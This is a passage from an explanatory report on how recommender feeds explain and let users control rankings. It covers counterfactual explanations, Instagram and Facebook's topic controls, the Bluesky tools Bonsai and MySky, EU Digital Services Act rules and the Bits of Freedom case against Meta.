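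Some very popular items have no counterfactual explanation, because the system recommends them whatever the user has done. "Popular with almost everyone" would be a more honest reason. Counterfactual explanations can also be implausible when they remove popular films from the user's history. Varasteh and colleagues imagine a science-fiction fan who reads that *Interstellar* would not have been recommended without *Star Wars*, *The Matrix*, *Blade Runner* and *2001*. The statement may be true, but a science-fiction fan is unlikely to have missed all four films. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) addresses this by taking into account how likely the altered history is.

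### From a reason to an action

"You liked similar videos" gives a user no specific action to take. A retrospective counterfactual explanation also comes after the recommendation, but it identifies the likes behind it and lets the user cancel them. It has high fidelity in one important respect, because the system has already run the model without those likes and the item no longer appeared. Users can repeat the test themselves. If TikTok's panel had listed the comments behind a video and let viewers revoke them, the false reason would have been immediately obvious on an account that had never commented. The platform would need to show the old and new lists side by side, because a feed that refreshes automatically would change even if the user revoked nothing.

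Revoking an action has a drawback when the action reflected what the user really liked. The woman in the example may have loved the zombie films and just want no more horror this week. Tan and colleagues suggest letting people delete an action or have the system disregard it. Having the system disregard it suits her better, because she keeps her record of what she has watched.

Revoking also can't bring in an item that the user misses. *Why-Not Explainable Graph Recommender* describes a method that finds actions to add or remove so that a missing item reaches the top of the list. The Facebook users who discovered hidden posts from close friends could have used such an explanation, but only after finding out that the posts existed.

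Previews can also leave out what an action removes. The prospective explanation in Tan's system lists only the items that an action will add, but the list has a fixed length, so each added item displaces another. Glassman and colleagues point out that omissions are especially hard to notice. The system already has the lists from before and after the action, so it could easily add a line showing which items will disappear.

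### MovieLens users adjust their own lists

Real users have tried a simpler form of preview. *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations* (Harper et al., 2015) describes an experiment on MovieLens in which users could press a button to shift their recommendations toward more or less popular films. The list changed immediately, so users could see which films had been added or removed before deciding whether to press again.

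Users said the adjusted list was more helpful for finding films, matched their preferences better and had a more suitable level of popularity than the original. Most wanted more popular films, a minority wanted more obscure ones, and some preferred to leave the list mostly unchanged, so no single setting would have satisfied them all.

People might have praised the adjusted list because they had made it themselves. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, since placebo sliders hardly raised satisfaction in later experiments. The MovieLens users could also see the films they were judging. But they were adjusting one simple property of the whole list, and the experiment doesn't show that people would cope equally well with a list of past actions to revoke. Varasteh and colleagues note that researchers still need to find out whether users understand such explanations and find them helpful.

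Few products let people experiment in this way. Zürn, Eiband and Buschek found in *What if?* that many current applications seem to offer limited support for "what if" questions about recommendations. Harper complains that music services offer only indirect control, through skips and thumbs-up, with unknown effects.

### Why forecasts go wrong

The MovieLens list showed an effect that had already happened. A forecast of how a like will change next week's recommendations is less certain, even if the platform calculates it honestly.

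One reason is that platforms retrain their models. Tan and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the history they fed into it. Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022), in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, tested the effect of retraining. They trained four recommenders on a full dataset, then retrained them after changing one randomly chosen action by one user, with all other sources of randomness removed. The recommendations changed drastically for all users. The models' average accuracy hardly changed, so a company that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed.

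Their largest dataset had 1.3 million actions, and one action probably matters less on a platform that records billions. But such a platform also gains far more than one new action between training runs. A like that would have added three cooking videos under Monday's model may add three others, or none, under Tuesday's. Retraining can also undo a revocation. In Tan's system, revoking a film only blanks it out of the history, and the model keeps what it learned from the film. Unless the platform also leaves the film out of the next training run, the film can keep influencing what the user sees.

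New items also make recommendations hard to forecast. A film site's catalogue changes slowly, but most of what a short-video app will show next week doesn't exist yet, so a forecast that lists specific videos will soon be out of date. A forecast such as "You will see more cooking videos" could remain true for longer, but it requires the platform to define cooking videos and say how many more.

Actions can also combine in ways that separate forecasts miss. Suppose a betting video scores 0.50 and needs more than 0.60 to enter a man's feed. Two football clips would each add 0.06 if he liked them. He first asks what each like would do by itself, and both times the correct answer is that the video will stay out. He then likes both clips, the score reaches 0.62, and the video appears. The platform would need 1,024 forecasts to cover every combination of ten possible likes.

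If the system counts only a user's last 100 actions, each new action pushes out the oldest. A new like may then change the feed partly because an old action no longer counts. In that case, removing the like without restoring the old action will not bring back the same list.

A platform could make more modest forecasts of how a like will change a user's feed by retraining its model several times on slightly different data, simulating the like in each version, and mentioning only the changes that nearly all versions predict. It could update the forecast after each action instead of assuming that the user will do nothing else. It could also keep a record for users to check: "Last week we said this like would bring more cooking videos. They made up 4 in 100 of your recommendations before and 11 in 100 since." Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so the platform would also need to estimate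 what the feed would have contained without the like.

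## Feeds whose ranking settings users can see and edit

Even when users have an accurate forecast of how a like will change their feed, liking posts is a clumsy way to request content, because people also like posts to please a friend or thank an author. Some platforms now have a settings page where users can say what they want to see and read a partial explanation of the ranking.

Instagram and Facebook show users a list of their inferred interests and let them edit it, but don't show the rest of the ranking process. Bonsai and MySky, which researchers built for the social network Bluesky, show the steps that produce the feed and let users change each one. All four give proactive explanations, but users' settings control much more of the ranking in Bonsai and MySky.

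### Instagram's and Facebook's lists of topics

Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" for Reels, its short-video feed, in December 2025 and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. Users tap an icon to see an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations, then type in topics they want to see more or less of. A change made in one place applies in all three, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated). Social Media Today, a trade publication, reports that Instagram draws the initial topics from each user's activity in the app.

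A recommended post may also carry a label such as "From Running", meaning Instagram chose it because of that interest. Tapping the label brings up related posts or lets the user update their preferences. This is a local, post-hoc explanation with a control attached, whereas TikTok puts its explanations and its tools for changing the feed in separate places. But because labels appear only on posts that reach the feed, someone who asks for less of a topic sees no sign of what Instagram has removed.

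Meta, which owns both platforms, announced a Facebook version on 13 October 2026. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide for brands, reports that users can manage topics for Feed and Reels from a menu. If they mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask a follow-up question, which they can answer in their own words. Facebook uses language models to interpret the answers, and Meta says recommendations can change within the same session. A man who rejects a betting video could explain that he doesn't want to see any betting content, which an ordinary "Not interested" button doesn't let him do.

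A list of topics is easy to read, but it may not match what the ranking model has learned. Suppose the model has learned that a woman watches slow, quiet videos late at night, whatever their subject. A summary might list her interests as "pottery, baking and trains". If she removes trains, she will keep getting quiet videos on other subjects and may think Instagram ignored her. The research-paper recommender Semantic Sanity avoided this problem because the terms users edited were the ones its model used to score papers. Instagram did not explain in its launch notices how closely its summary follows its ranking model.

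### How much an edit counts against a view

Users also need to know how much weight their edits carry when their behaviour conflicts with them. Meta has published little about this. Postoria reports that the new preferences supplement rather than replace signals such as viewing and engagement, and that Meta's announcement gave no formula for weighting the preferences. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports from Meta's engineering blog that Facebook gives newly added interests extra weight for a limited period. Instagram's notices do not mention weights.

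The limited period could matter a lot. In an invented example, a woman adds pottery to her interests, and Facebook gives the topic 20 extra points for two weeks. Each pottery video she watches to the end adds 1 lasting point. If she watches 15, pottery still has 15 points when the extra points expire. If she skips them all because she is tired in the evenings, pottery has no points left and disappears from her feed, even though she never removed it from her list.

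If Facebook works this way, a topic the user adds is shown on trial, and whether it stays depends on her behaviour. That suits someone curious about pottery, but it doesn't help someone who wants a feed that differs from her habits, and she has the most reason to open the settings. Meta may also give stated interests some permanent weight, in which case her choice would last longer.

Threads, Meta's text-based network, has a related feature called "Dear Algo", whose requests last three days, according to the title of PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Meta's examples included asking for more posts during live basketball games and fewer about a television show the user hasn't watched yet. Three days is a sensible limit, and users who know it can tell an expired request from one that failed. However, Meta's *User Control* covers Dear Algo and Your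 Algorithm in a single sentence that doesn't mention how long either lasts.

Researchers could measure how much an edit changes a feed by using cloned accounts, as Kaplan and colleagues did for TikTok's "Not interested" button. Four accounts would first watch betting videos until these filled a large part of their feeds. Two would then keep watching them and two would skip them, and one account in each pair would also edit its settings to ask for less betting. Comparing the feeds of the two accounts that kept watching would show how much the edit matters when the user's behaviour contradicts it. In the TikTok study, the accounts pressed the button on every unwanted video, but people edit a topic list once and expect the edit to last.

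Such an audit would need repeating, since Meta's June 2026 public description, *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, states that the models and their input signals change frequently.

### From a sentence to a ranked feed

Bonsai avoids the conflict between users' edits and their behaviour by not using the behaviour. In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026) call a feed "intentional" if it follows goals that people state and "emergent" if a system infers what they want from use. TikTok's For You feed is emergent and personalised. Twitter's old chronological feed was intentional, because users chose whom to follow, but it applied the same rule to everyone. Bonsai is meant to be both intentional and personalised.

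It builds a feed in four stages:

1. **Planning.** The user describes the feed in ordinary language, for example as "new research on quantum computing". A language model turns this into suggested sources and a list of things to include or limit. It draws on a database of 1,277 existing Bluesky feeds, 300 lists and 205 starter packs, which are sets of accounts that someone has put together. The user can change any suggestion.
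2. **Sourcing.** Bonsai collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back 96 hours. It then checks for new posts every 30 minutes.
3. **Curating.** A language model compares each post, including its images, with the user's preferences and scores it from 0 to 10. Strongly preferred content gets 8 to 10, preferred content 5 to 7, and content that the user didn't mention 3 or 4. Content to show less often gets 1 or 2. Bonsai removes posts that score 0, which is the score for anything the user never wants to see.
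4. **Ranking.** Bonsai orders the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity. The user chooses the balance from four presets: "Focused", "Fresh", "Balanced" and "Trending".

Relevance is the score from the curating stage. Popularity is

likes + 3 × reposts + 2 × replies

Bonsai combines the three with a weighted Borda count, a method from voting. Each post earns points for its place in each of three orderings, and the system multiplies those points by the weights the user chose. The table shows a simple version with invented posts and weights, where first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0.

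| Post | Relevance | Age | Popularity | Points (relevance, recency, popularity) | Total with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New laboratory result | 9 | 20 hours | 12 | 2, 0, 0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Conference news | 6 | 1 hour | 80 | 1, 2, 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Joke about physicists | 4 | 5 hours | 410 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The laboratory result ranks first when most of the weight is on relevance, but the joke ranks first when most of it is on popularity, even though the user never asked for jokes. The joke is about five times as popular as the conference news but would earn the same 2 points if it were only slightly more popular, so a viral post cannot outrank everything else just by having a huge lead in popularity.

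Users can follow these steps, but not how the language model arrived at a 9 for the laboratory result. If they read the post and disagree with the score, they can rewrite the instruction and see whether the score changes. El Malki and colleagues call this "procedural transparency," meaning that people can see and understand the process that builds the feed, even though one part of it is a model that nobody can fully explain.

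### Fifteen people and 36 feeds

El Malki and colleagues gave Bonsai to 15 Bluesky users, 14 of them academics, in July and August 2025 and interviewed each user twice. The users built 36 feeds and used Bonsai for a median of 11 days.

Seven annotators checked whether Bonsai's feeds matched what their owners had asked for. Each compared 60 posts with the owners' written instructions, and the sample covered 14 randomly selected feeds. They judged 70% of the posts relevant, 16% irrelevant and 7% so unsuitable that Bonsai should have excluded them.

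This is better evidence of effective control than a questionnaire because it comes from the feeds themselves, but it lacks a comparison. A user who picks twenty physicists as sources will get many relevant posts even if the curating stage does nothing, so the researchers also needed ratings of posts from the same sources without that stage. The annotators also could not judge relevant posts that Bonsai had left out. An error rate of 7% means about one post in fourteen, which is tolerable for someone avoiding football but not for someone avoiding a subject that distresses them.

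Participants reported that they could ask for things other controls could not give them. One had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky and still saw political posts. Bonsai let this person read researchers' posts about their work without seeing the same researchers' posts about politics. Filtering by account can't separate these two kinds of post, and filtering by keyword does so poorly.

Bonsai also separated liking and following from controlling the feed. One participant enjoyed being able to like, reply and repost without worrying about the effect on future recommendations. Another felt that being a good member of the community meant following certain academics, even if their posts weren't interesting. On most platforms, these people would have to choose between being polite and having the feed they want. The museum users who deliberately underrated Asian art had a similar problem. A better explanation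 of what a like does would make users more aware of this conflict, but only a separate control could remove it.

For six of the 15 participants, the first feed fell short of expectations, and they either stopped using it or built another. One of them had asked for posts from people nearby and from accounts that their contacts followed. Bonsai had no location data and could not suggest accounts that way, but it accepted the request and suggested what it could.

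Controls that accept ordinary language carry a particular risk that people will believe they have set a rule that doesn't exist. A slider allows only the requests its designers planned for, but people can type anything into a text box, and the system may not tell them which parts of a request it can't carry out. El Malki and colleagues acknowledge that future versions of their system should make its limits clearer.

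Participants also wanted more explanation from the system before they could use and trust their feeds. They had written the instructions themselves, so they needed to know how Bonsai had applied them. Users who can edit their feed's settings can therefore still need post-hoc explanations.

### MySky's sliders

MySky offers both. Its settings panel is proactive, and a "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel explains individual posts afterwards. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University introduced the feed in an article published by DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. The settings follow the usual stages of a recommender, and the article shows them with these values:

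| Stage | Setting | Value shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | How far back to look | 7 days |
| Sources | Posts from accounts the user follows | 30% |
| Sources | Posts liked by those accounts | 20% |
| Sources | Authors and topics the user has liked | 25% |
| Sources | Popular posts from the whole network | 25% |
| Ranking | Engaging | 0.50 |
| Ranking | Constructive | 0.50 |
| Ranking | Politics | 1.0 |
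| Diversification | Penalties for repeated authors and repeated topics | |

The four shares always add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the others. If a user wants 60% of posts to come from accounts she follows, instead of 30%, the share left for everything else falls from 70% to 40%. She can see this trade-off here, but on Instagram she can add topics to her list without seeing that each one competes with the rest for space.

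These shares apply to the candidates, and the finished feed may have a different mix. Suppose MySky gathers 100 posts, 30 of them from accounts the user follows, and she reads the top 20. If the posts from those accounts score poorly, only two may be among the 20, and she could conclude that the slider is broken. According to AT Protocol's *MySky*, an article by Stray, the "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel shows where a post came from and how each part of the ranking contributed to its position. She could see from the panel that the posts she wanted were candidates but ranked too low, and change the right setting.

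Because MySky is open source, outsiders can check whether the panel matches the program, which they can't do with TikTok's. The engagement score is still hard to interpret because it comes from a machine-learning model that predicts how likely each user is to like or reply to a post. The user can learn that predicted engagement helped a post, and by how much, but not why the model predicted she would reply.

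"Constructive" needs more explanation than "recent" or "popular" because it depends on a value judgement. MySky's designers apply the term to posts that show reasoned argument, personal experience, curiosity, respect or a real attempt to communicate across differences. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) stresses that angry posts can qualify. Stray reports that feeds of this kind reduced people's hostility towards political opponents in an earlier experiment, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

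DiResta and Stray argue that every ranking contains values, so designers should state theirs and let users change them. MySky users can turn "Constructive" down to get something closer to an ordinary engagement feed, but they can't change what counts as constructive. In September 2026 Stray announced an upcoming feature that would score posts against a user's own description, which would give users more say over the qualities used to rank their feeds.

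*GreenEarth is now MySky* (Stray, 2026) reports that MySky had more than 60,000 daily users by late August 2026. That is far more than any research prototype discussed here, and it shows that a feed with open settings can attract people outside a laboratory. Daily use is not evidence that people curate their feeds, since many may simply like the default mix, though the subtitle of Tech and Social Cohesion's article describes thousands of people "curating" their feeds with MySky. DiResta and Stray warn of the power of default settings on other platforms, and the same is true of theirs. The share of users who changed a setting and kept the change would better measure how much control people exercise.

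### Seeing what a setting has done

Some designers have tried to connect settings to their effects more directly. Wu and colleagues built a clickable mock-up that looked like TikTok, with sliders for five kinds of data: demographics, search history, interaction patterns, stated interests and social connections. Each video had an icon whose colour showed which kind of data had contributed most, such as blue for demographics or green for interaction patterns. Raising the slider for interaction patterns should have produced more green icons in the feed.

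The researchers interviewed 19 people as they tried the mock-up. Its features helped participants understand why content appeared and how their actions could influence it. But the mock-up only simulated an application, so the interviews are evidence that the design made sense to people but don't show that it would give them effective control.

The icons would also give users only part of the information they want. More green icons would confirm that the slider had changed which data the system used, but they would not show a woman who moved it to get rid of diet videos whether she was getting fewer of them. Another feature, the "Data Diary", would be more useful for this because it logs how searches, follows and skips have changed the type and frequency of recommended content over the past few months. It would help users check the results of their changes, as people in the *PILOT* study wanted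 to do.

Some of the change a diary records might have happened anyway, as with any before-and-after comparison. A preview that compares two versions of the same feed avoids this problem but shows only the immediate effect.

### Trouble putting a preference into words

Settings help only if people can say what they want. One Bonsai participant kept seeing posts that promoted tools but weren't quite advertisements, and couldn't define them well enough to exclude them. Another found it hard to describe their sense of humour. A third compared the difficulty to that of a judge who said he couldn't define obscenity but knew it when he saw it.

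Other participants knew what to write but felt uncomfortable writing it. One wanted to see less about a political conflict that was harming their mental health, but felt wrong writing that down when other people had to live through it. Another accepted that ordinary feeds also create echo chambers, but felt bad about writing the rules for one. People avoid this discomfort when a feed infers their preferences, because they don't have to make the decision themselves. This isn't clearly an advantage, since the participant who felt bad about creating an echo chamber had noticed a problem worth considering.

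Participants suggested giving Bonsai examples of posts they liked or disliked. This would help with humour, but the system would again have to guess what users want. If someone rejects three posts about new software, the system must work out whether they object to the software, the self-promotion or the authors. It could show its guess as an editable sentence, such as "Fewer posts in which people promote their own tools". The user would then only need to recognise the right description, which is easier than writing one.

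Users' preferences may also conflict, as they did when FeedVis participants sorted friends and then posts. A settings page could show the two results side by side and let the user choose.

### Effort and untouched settings

Bonsai made it much quicker to build a feed. A participant with experience of older tools, which require users to combine keywords and filters, estimated that a similar feed would have taken hours. In Bonsai it took five minutes. Maintaining the feed was more work, and people disagreed about whether it was worth it:

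- Four participants put in considerable effort and thought it had paid off. One spent an extra five minutes adding particular accounts and said that this sharpened the feed dramatically.
- Five were satisfied with their first feed, edited it little and saw no point in doing more.
- The remaining six were those whose first feed had disappointed them. One saw it as a hard trade-off, because the tool was supposed to save time but needed time to improve.

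Participants who had used other feed-building tools, or who badly wanted a particular feed, were more willing to keep working on theirs, while those used to ordinary feeds expected results without effort. The general public would probably put in less work than these 15 people, who volunteered for a study of feed-building and received a $50 gift card for the interviews.

Settings can work even when people rarely use them. The five who stopped editing had already said what they wanted, and Bonsai kept applying it. They exercised control once, as people do when they choose a newspaper. Low use is worrying when users can't find the settings or don't believe they work, but in a usage log these users look the same as those who leave the settings alone because they are content.

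Some people object to the tools themselves. Bluesky presented Attie, its AI feed-builder, as a way to return power to users. MediaCat UK's *Bluesky trials agentic social app* reports that existing users disliked it and Attie's account became one of the most blocked on the network within a day. They may have been rejecting AI rather than control over their feeds, but designers who rely on language models to make feeds easier to customize will lose some of the people they hope to help.

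Two Bonsai participants saw no need for such tools because they felt they could already shape a feed through likes, "Not interested" buttons and careful clicking. Others said asking for less of something had never worked for them. Without measurements from their feeds, it's impossible to tell whether the two confident participants were better at shaping their feeds or hadn't noticed when their efforts failed.

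### Who is responsible for a bad feed

Critics see a more serious problem than effort. In an opinion piece about Meta's controls, The Monexus (2026) argued that platforms have gradually shifted the burden of bad recommendations onto their users. It accepted that the controls are real but predicted that they would hardly change how Meta's users behave as a whole. In its view, their main use is to give Meta an answer when regulators ask what it has done. The prediction is not a measurement, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because a control that works well for the few people who use it could still serve as an excuse for the feed that everyone else gets.

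Companies that earn money from attention have little reason to let users' stated preferences override habits that keep them watching. El Malki and colleagues cite figures from Twitter, where users kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts per day. When Meta tested partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Editing a topic list changes a feed less than making it chronological does, and might even increase use by making recommendations more relevant.

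El Malki and colleagues want to reduce the burden on users. In Bonsai, language models do much of the initial work, and the researchers see promise in hybrid feeds that combine stated goals with signals from behaviour. A hybrid would spare people from describing everything, but it would again have to choose between goals and behaviour when they conflict, and it would need to show users how it chooses.

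MySky's designers take more responsibility for the feed people get when they don't change the settings. *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* (Stray, 2026) argues that at least one public algorithm should aim to be good both for its users and for society. MySky's default ranking gives constructiveness as much weight as engagement, so users who never open the settings panel still get a feed that the designers are prepared to defend.

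The charge of shifting responsibility is therefore strongest where users are asked to steer their feeds without being given the power to do so. Suppose the man who is trying to stop gambling asks Facebook to show him less betting and then, on a bad evening, watches three betting videos to the end. If more betting videos follow, Facebook can point out that he had a control and his own behaviour overrode it. But Facebook decided how much three views should count against a written request, and he could neither see nor change that decision. On MySky, he could at least see how much engagement counts and turn it down. On Bonsai, he could choose "never show" for betting, and the views would not count at all.

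## What the EU Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain

Meta, TikTok and the makers of MySky offer most of their explanations and controls voluntarily, but the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) legally requires platforms to explain their rankings. The act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and two of its articles deal directly with recommender systems.

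### Articles 27 and 38

Article 27 covers nearly all online platforms that use recommenders. It has three parts:

- The platform must set out the "main parameters" of its recommenders in its terms and conditions, in plain and intelligible language, along with any options for changing them.
- These parameters must explain why the system suggests certain information. They must include at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.
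- If users can choose between several ways of ordering content, they must be able to select and change their preferred option at any time. The control must be directly and easily accessible from the part of the interface where the ranking appears.

Because a platform that offers no options has none to disclose, Article 38 also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that is not based on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests.

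Article 27 requires a proactive, global explanation. Platforms must explain "why certain information is suggested" in their terms and conditions, which are the same for everyone, so they don't have to give a reason for each post. Solarova and colleagues report that some explanatory features documented in earlier research on TikTok had disappeared by the time they wrote; Article 27 did not oblige TikTok to keep them.

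The law is stricter about advertising. Article 26 requires platforms to show, with each advertisement, the main parameters that determined who would see it. This may help explain why Guo and Wei found that cues about ads appeared beside the item four times as often as cues about ranking.

It is less clear what a feed without profiling may contain. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), which discusses a draft of the law, points out that a strict reading could rule out even a chronological feed, because users reveal their interests by choosing whom to follow. It suggests instead requiring platforms to offer a feed personalised only by what users explicitly ask for. Bonsai would meet that standard. But a platform can satisfy Article 38 with a feed that isn't based on anything the user asked for, so the article helps users opt out of a personalised ranking but doesn't help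 them control one.

### Explanations before and after a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people stronger rights over some automated decisions. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. It also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Legal scholars have disagreed about whether this includes the reasons for an individual decision.

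Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi call an explanation given before a decision "ex ante" and one given after it "ex post". They argue that only an ex post explanation can give the reasons for a specific decision.

On one reading, the GDPR guarantees only general information about how a system makes decisions. Companies must provide this information when they collect a person's data, before any decision exists, and the provision on requesting information later uses the same wording. The GDPR mentions an explanation of "the decision reached" only in a recital, part of the preamble that guides interpretation but creates no duties by itself. On this reading, a loan applicant could learn that the lender's system considers income and debts, but not that her credit card debt led to the refusal.

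Selbst and Powles disagreed, because the applicant can hardly contest her refusal without knowing what caused it. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice largely settled the dispute in favour of a right to explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

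This right probably doesn't cover most feeds, because a single recommendation rarely affects anyone as much as a refused loan does. In *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, Fabbri (2026) argues that recommenders can fall under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions because they rely on profiling, but that companies can invoke exceptions for contracts and consent. Fabbri also sees the Digital Services Act as a step towards a right to explanation. For feeds, though, the Act mainly provides for explanation before the fact rather than after it.

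The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain one kind of ranking decision after the fact. When a platform demotes a post for breaking its rules, it must tell the author why. The author's followers, who might otherwise have seen the post, are not notified.

### What counts as a main parameter

The law doesn't define "main parameters" or "plain and intelligible language", so platforms have written their own definitions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares those used in the law's first round of audits. Snap, which makes Snapchat, defined main parameters as the primary factors determining a recommender's output, while TikTok included only broad categories of signals. According to Fabbri, Instagram defined them more technically, as the most important predictions its models make, such as whether a user will comment, and the most important data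 behind each prediction.

These differences determine how much a reader can learn. In the earlier example with three posts, likes counted for 60% of the score and comments for 40%. A platform using TikTok's definition could disclose only that it considers "interactions", while one using Instagram's would have to name likes and comments. Neither definition requires disclosing the percentages, although Article 27 requires reasons for the parameters' relative importance. X's auditors noted that these reasons may change because of the kind of models X uses.

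TikTok also took a narrow view of the options it must disclose. It excluded tools that limit the pool of content, arguing that they don't change the main parameters. But a user who blocks betting videos probably cares more about whether they disappear than about which stage of the recommender removes them.

Other disclosures have been hard to find or incomplete. *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation* (2023) examined six platforms under an earlier EU regulation that also required ranking information in the terms and conditions. Not all the platforms consistently put it there, though most had a main web page about ranking. Fabbri found that Facebook's page on the main parameters of its notification recommenders appeared blank before an update in March 2025.

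It is harder to establish whether ordinary people understand the disclosures. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's list of methods auditors used includes reading the terms and conditions and questioning managers, but no tests with readers. An auditor could easily run such a test by showing people the page and asking which of two posts would rank higher. *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023), an analysis of responses to an EU consultation, found that most respondents thought no good information about recommenders was available. But people who answer a consultation probably have stronger opinions than most users, and these responses came before Article 27 applied.

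### Bits of Freedom against Meta

The clearest test of Articles 27 and 38 so far is a dispute between Meta and Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. In April 2025, Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator that Meta would not let users keep a feed without profiling as their default. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Bits of Freedom went to the District Court of Amsterdam after Meta refused its demands and talks failed.

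Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed, but it reverted to the profiled feed the next time users opened the app. Moving between sections, for example from the home page to Reels, could also undo their choice. Users who expected the setting to last were therefore back in a profiled feed they hadn't asked for, as some Facebook users in earlier research had been.

On 2 October 2025 the court ruled that Meta had broken Articles 27(3) and 38. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that people have to take an active step to select the other feed, so opening a different section cannot count as a decision to undo that choice. It also found that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. The court ordered Meta to keep each user's choice and to make the option easy to reach in the sections where it was not.

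Bits of Freedom had asked for a fast, provisional ruling because of the Dutch parliamentary election on 29 October. The day before the election, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so voters went through the campaign without the lasting choice Bits of Freedom had sought.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgment of 10 March, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), records that Meta introduced the changes on 6 January for all but about 4% of users, who had to wait until mid-March. The court upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million, partly because Meta could have reached the lower limit in 50 days at €100,000 a day.

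The appeal judgment gives only limited support to the reading of Articles 27 and 38. Meta had withdrawn its main objections before the hearing, so the judges dealt mostly with urgency and penalties and did not decide again whether Meta had broken the law. They rejected a complaint that a small downward arrow was too obscure a way to reach Instagram's other feed. They did not address the complaint that people who choose the non-profiled feed lose some functions, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to it.

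The order covers only Dutch users, and Meta is still contesting it. Meta told Reuters that it was confident it complied with the law and would challenge the ruling in full proceedings (*Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*, 2026). According to Fabbri, Bits of Freedom announced in May that Meta had also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which can check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but does not reassess the facts. In an answer published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government told parliament that the ruling did not create a stricter national standard and that the EU Court of Justice has the final word on the law.

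### Whether people choose the other feed

There is no good public figure for how many people use the non-profiled feeds. In August 2025 the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, was still looking for contractors to help measure how often users switch to them. Fabbri leaves open whether people will use the control they now have.

Figures for other tools suggest that few people might use a chronological feed. According to internal company documents cited in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk*, 1.5% of TikTok users turned on screen-time breaks in the year to January 2025, and 0.15% of minors on Facebook were enrolled in its parental supervision tools as of March 2025. But these tools interrupt or restrict people, while a chronological feed might simply show them more of their friends' posts.

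Even an accurate count of chronological-feed users from before 2026 would have been misleading for Meta's platforms. Suppose 100 people choose the chronological feed on Monday and all want to keep it. If they have to choose it again when they reopen the app on Tuesday and only 20 do, Meta would count 20 users that day, and the other 80 would appear to prefer the profiled feed.

The Dutch order allows a better measurement. Researchers could compare how many people used the non-profiled feed before and after January 2026, in the Netherlands and in a country where the setting still lapses. The 4% of users who kept the old interface until March would be an even better comparison group if Meta selected them at random. A rise in use of the non-profiled feed among people with the new interface would show how much the old design had kept them from choosing it.

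### What the European Commission has done

The Commission has made less use of Articles 27 and 38. In October 2024 it asked YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok for information about their recommenders (SCL, *European Commission requests for information about recommender systems*). In June 2025 it accepted binding commitments from the online marketplace AliExpress, including some on the transparency of its recommender. But Fabbri reported in July 2026 that the Commission had still not published an official interpretation of Article 27(3), the provision at the centre of the Dutch case.

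The Commission's recent cases against recommenders instead rely on Articles 34 and 35, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to users' mental health. On 10 July 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram broke the law. According to the announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta needs to make its recommender less focused on engagement. Verfassungsblog's commentary *Press-Release Governance* (2026) called the announcement's legal basis contestable.

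On 6 November, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding about TikTok's ranking. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which the feed responds to a user's interest in sadness or body image with more and more of the same. The videos were legal and within TikTok's rules, but officials considered them harmful because of the repetition.

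Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the Commission, as part of its case against TikTok, found that pressing "Not interested" stops working after a while. The experiment by Kaplan and colleagues did not test this, so its more favourable result may also be right. The Commission keeps its test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outsiders cannot check its finding.

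Both findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Why seeing a system is not governing it

None of these cases against Meta and TikTok depended on users reading the terms and conditions. This fits an argument that Ananny and Crawford made in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), where they discuss ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. Several apply to Article 27:

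- Information changes little if the people who receive it have no power to act on it.
- Transparency puts the work on individuals, who have to find the information, interpret it and decide what to do.
- People can see the parts of a system without understanding how it behaves.
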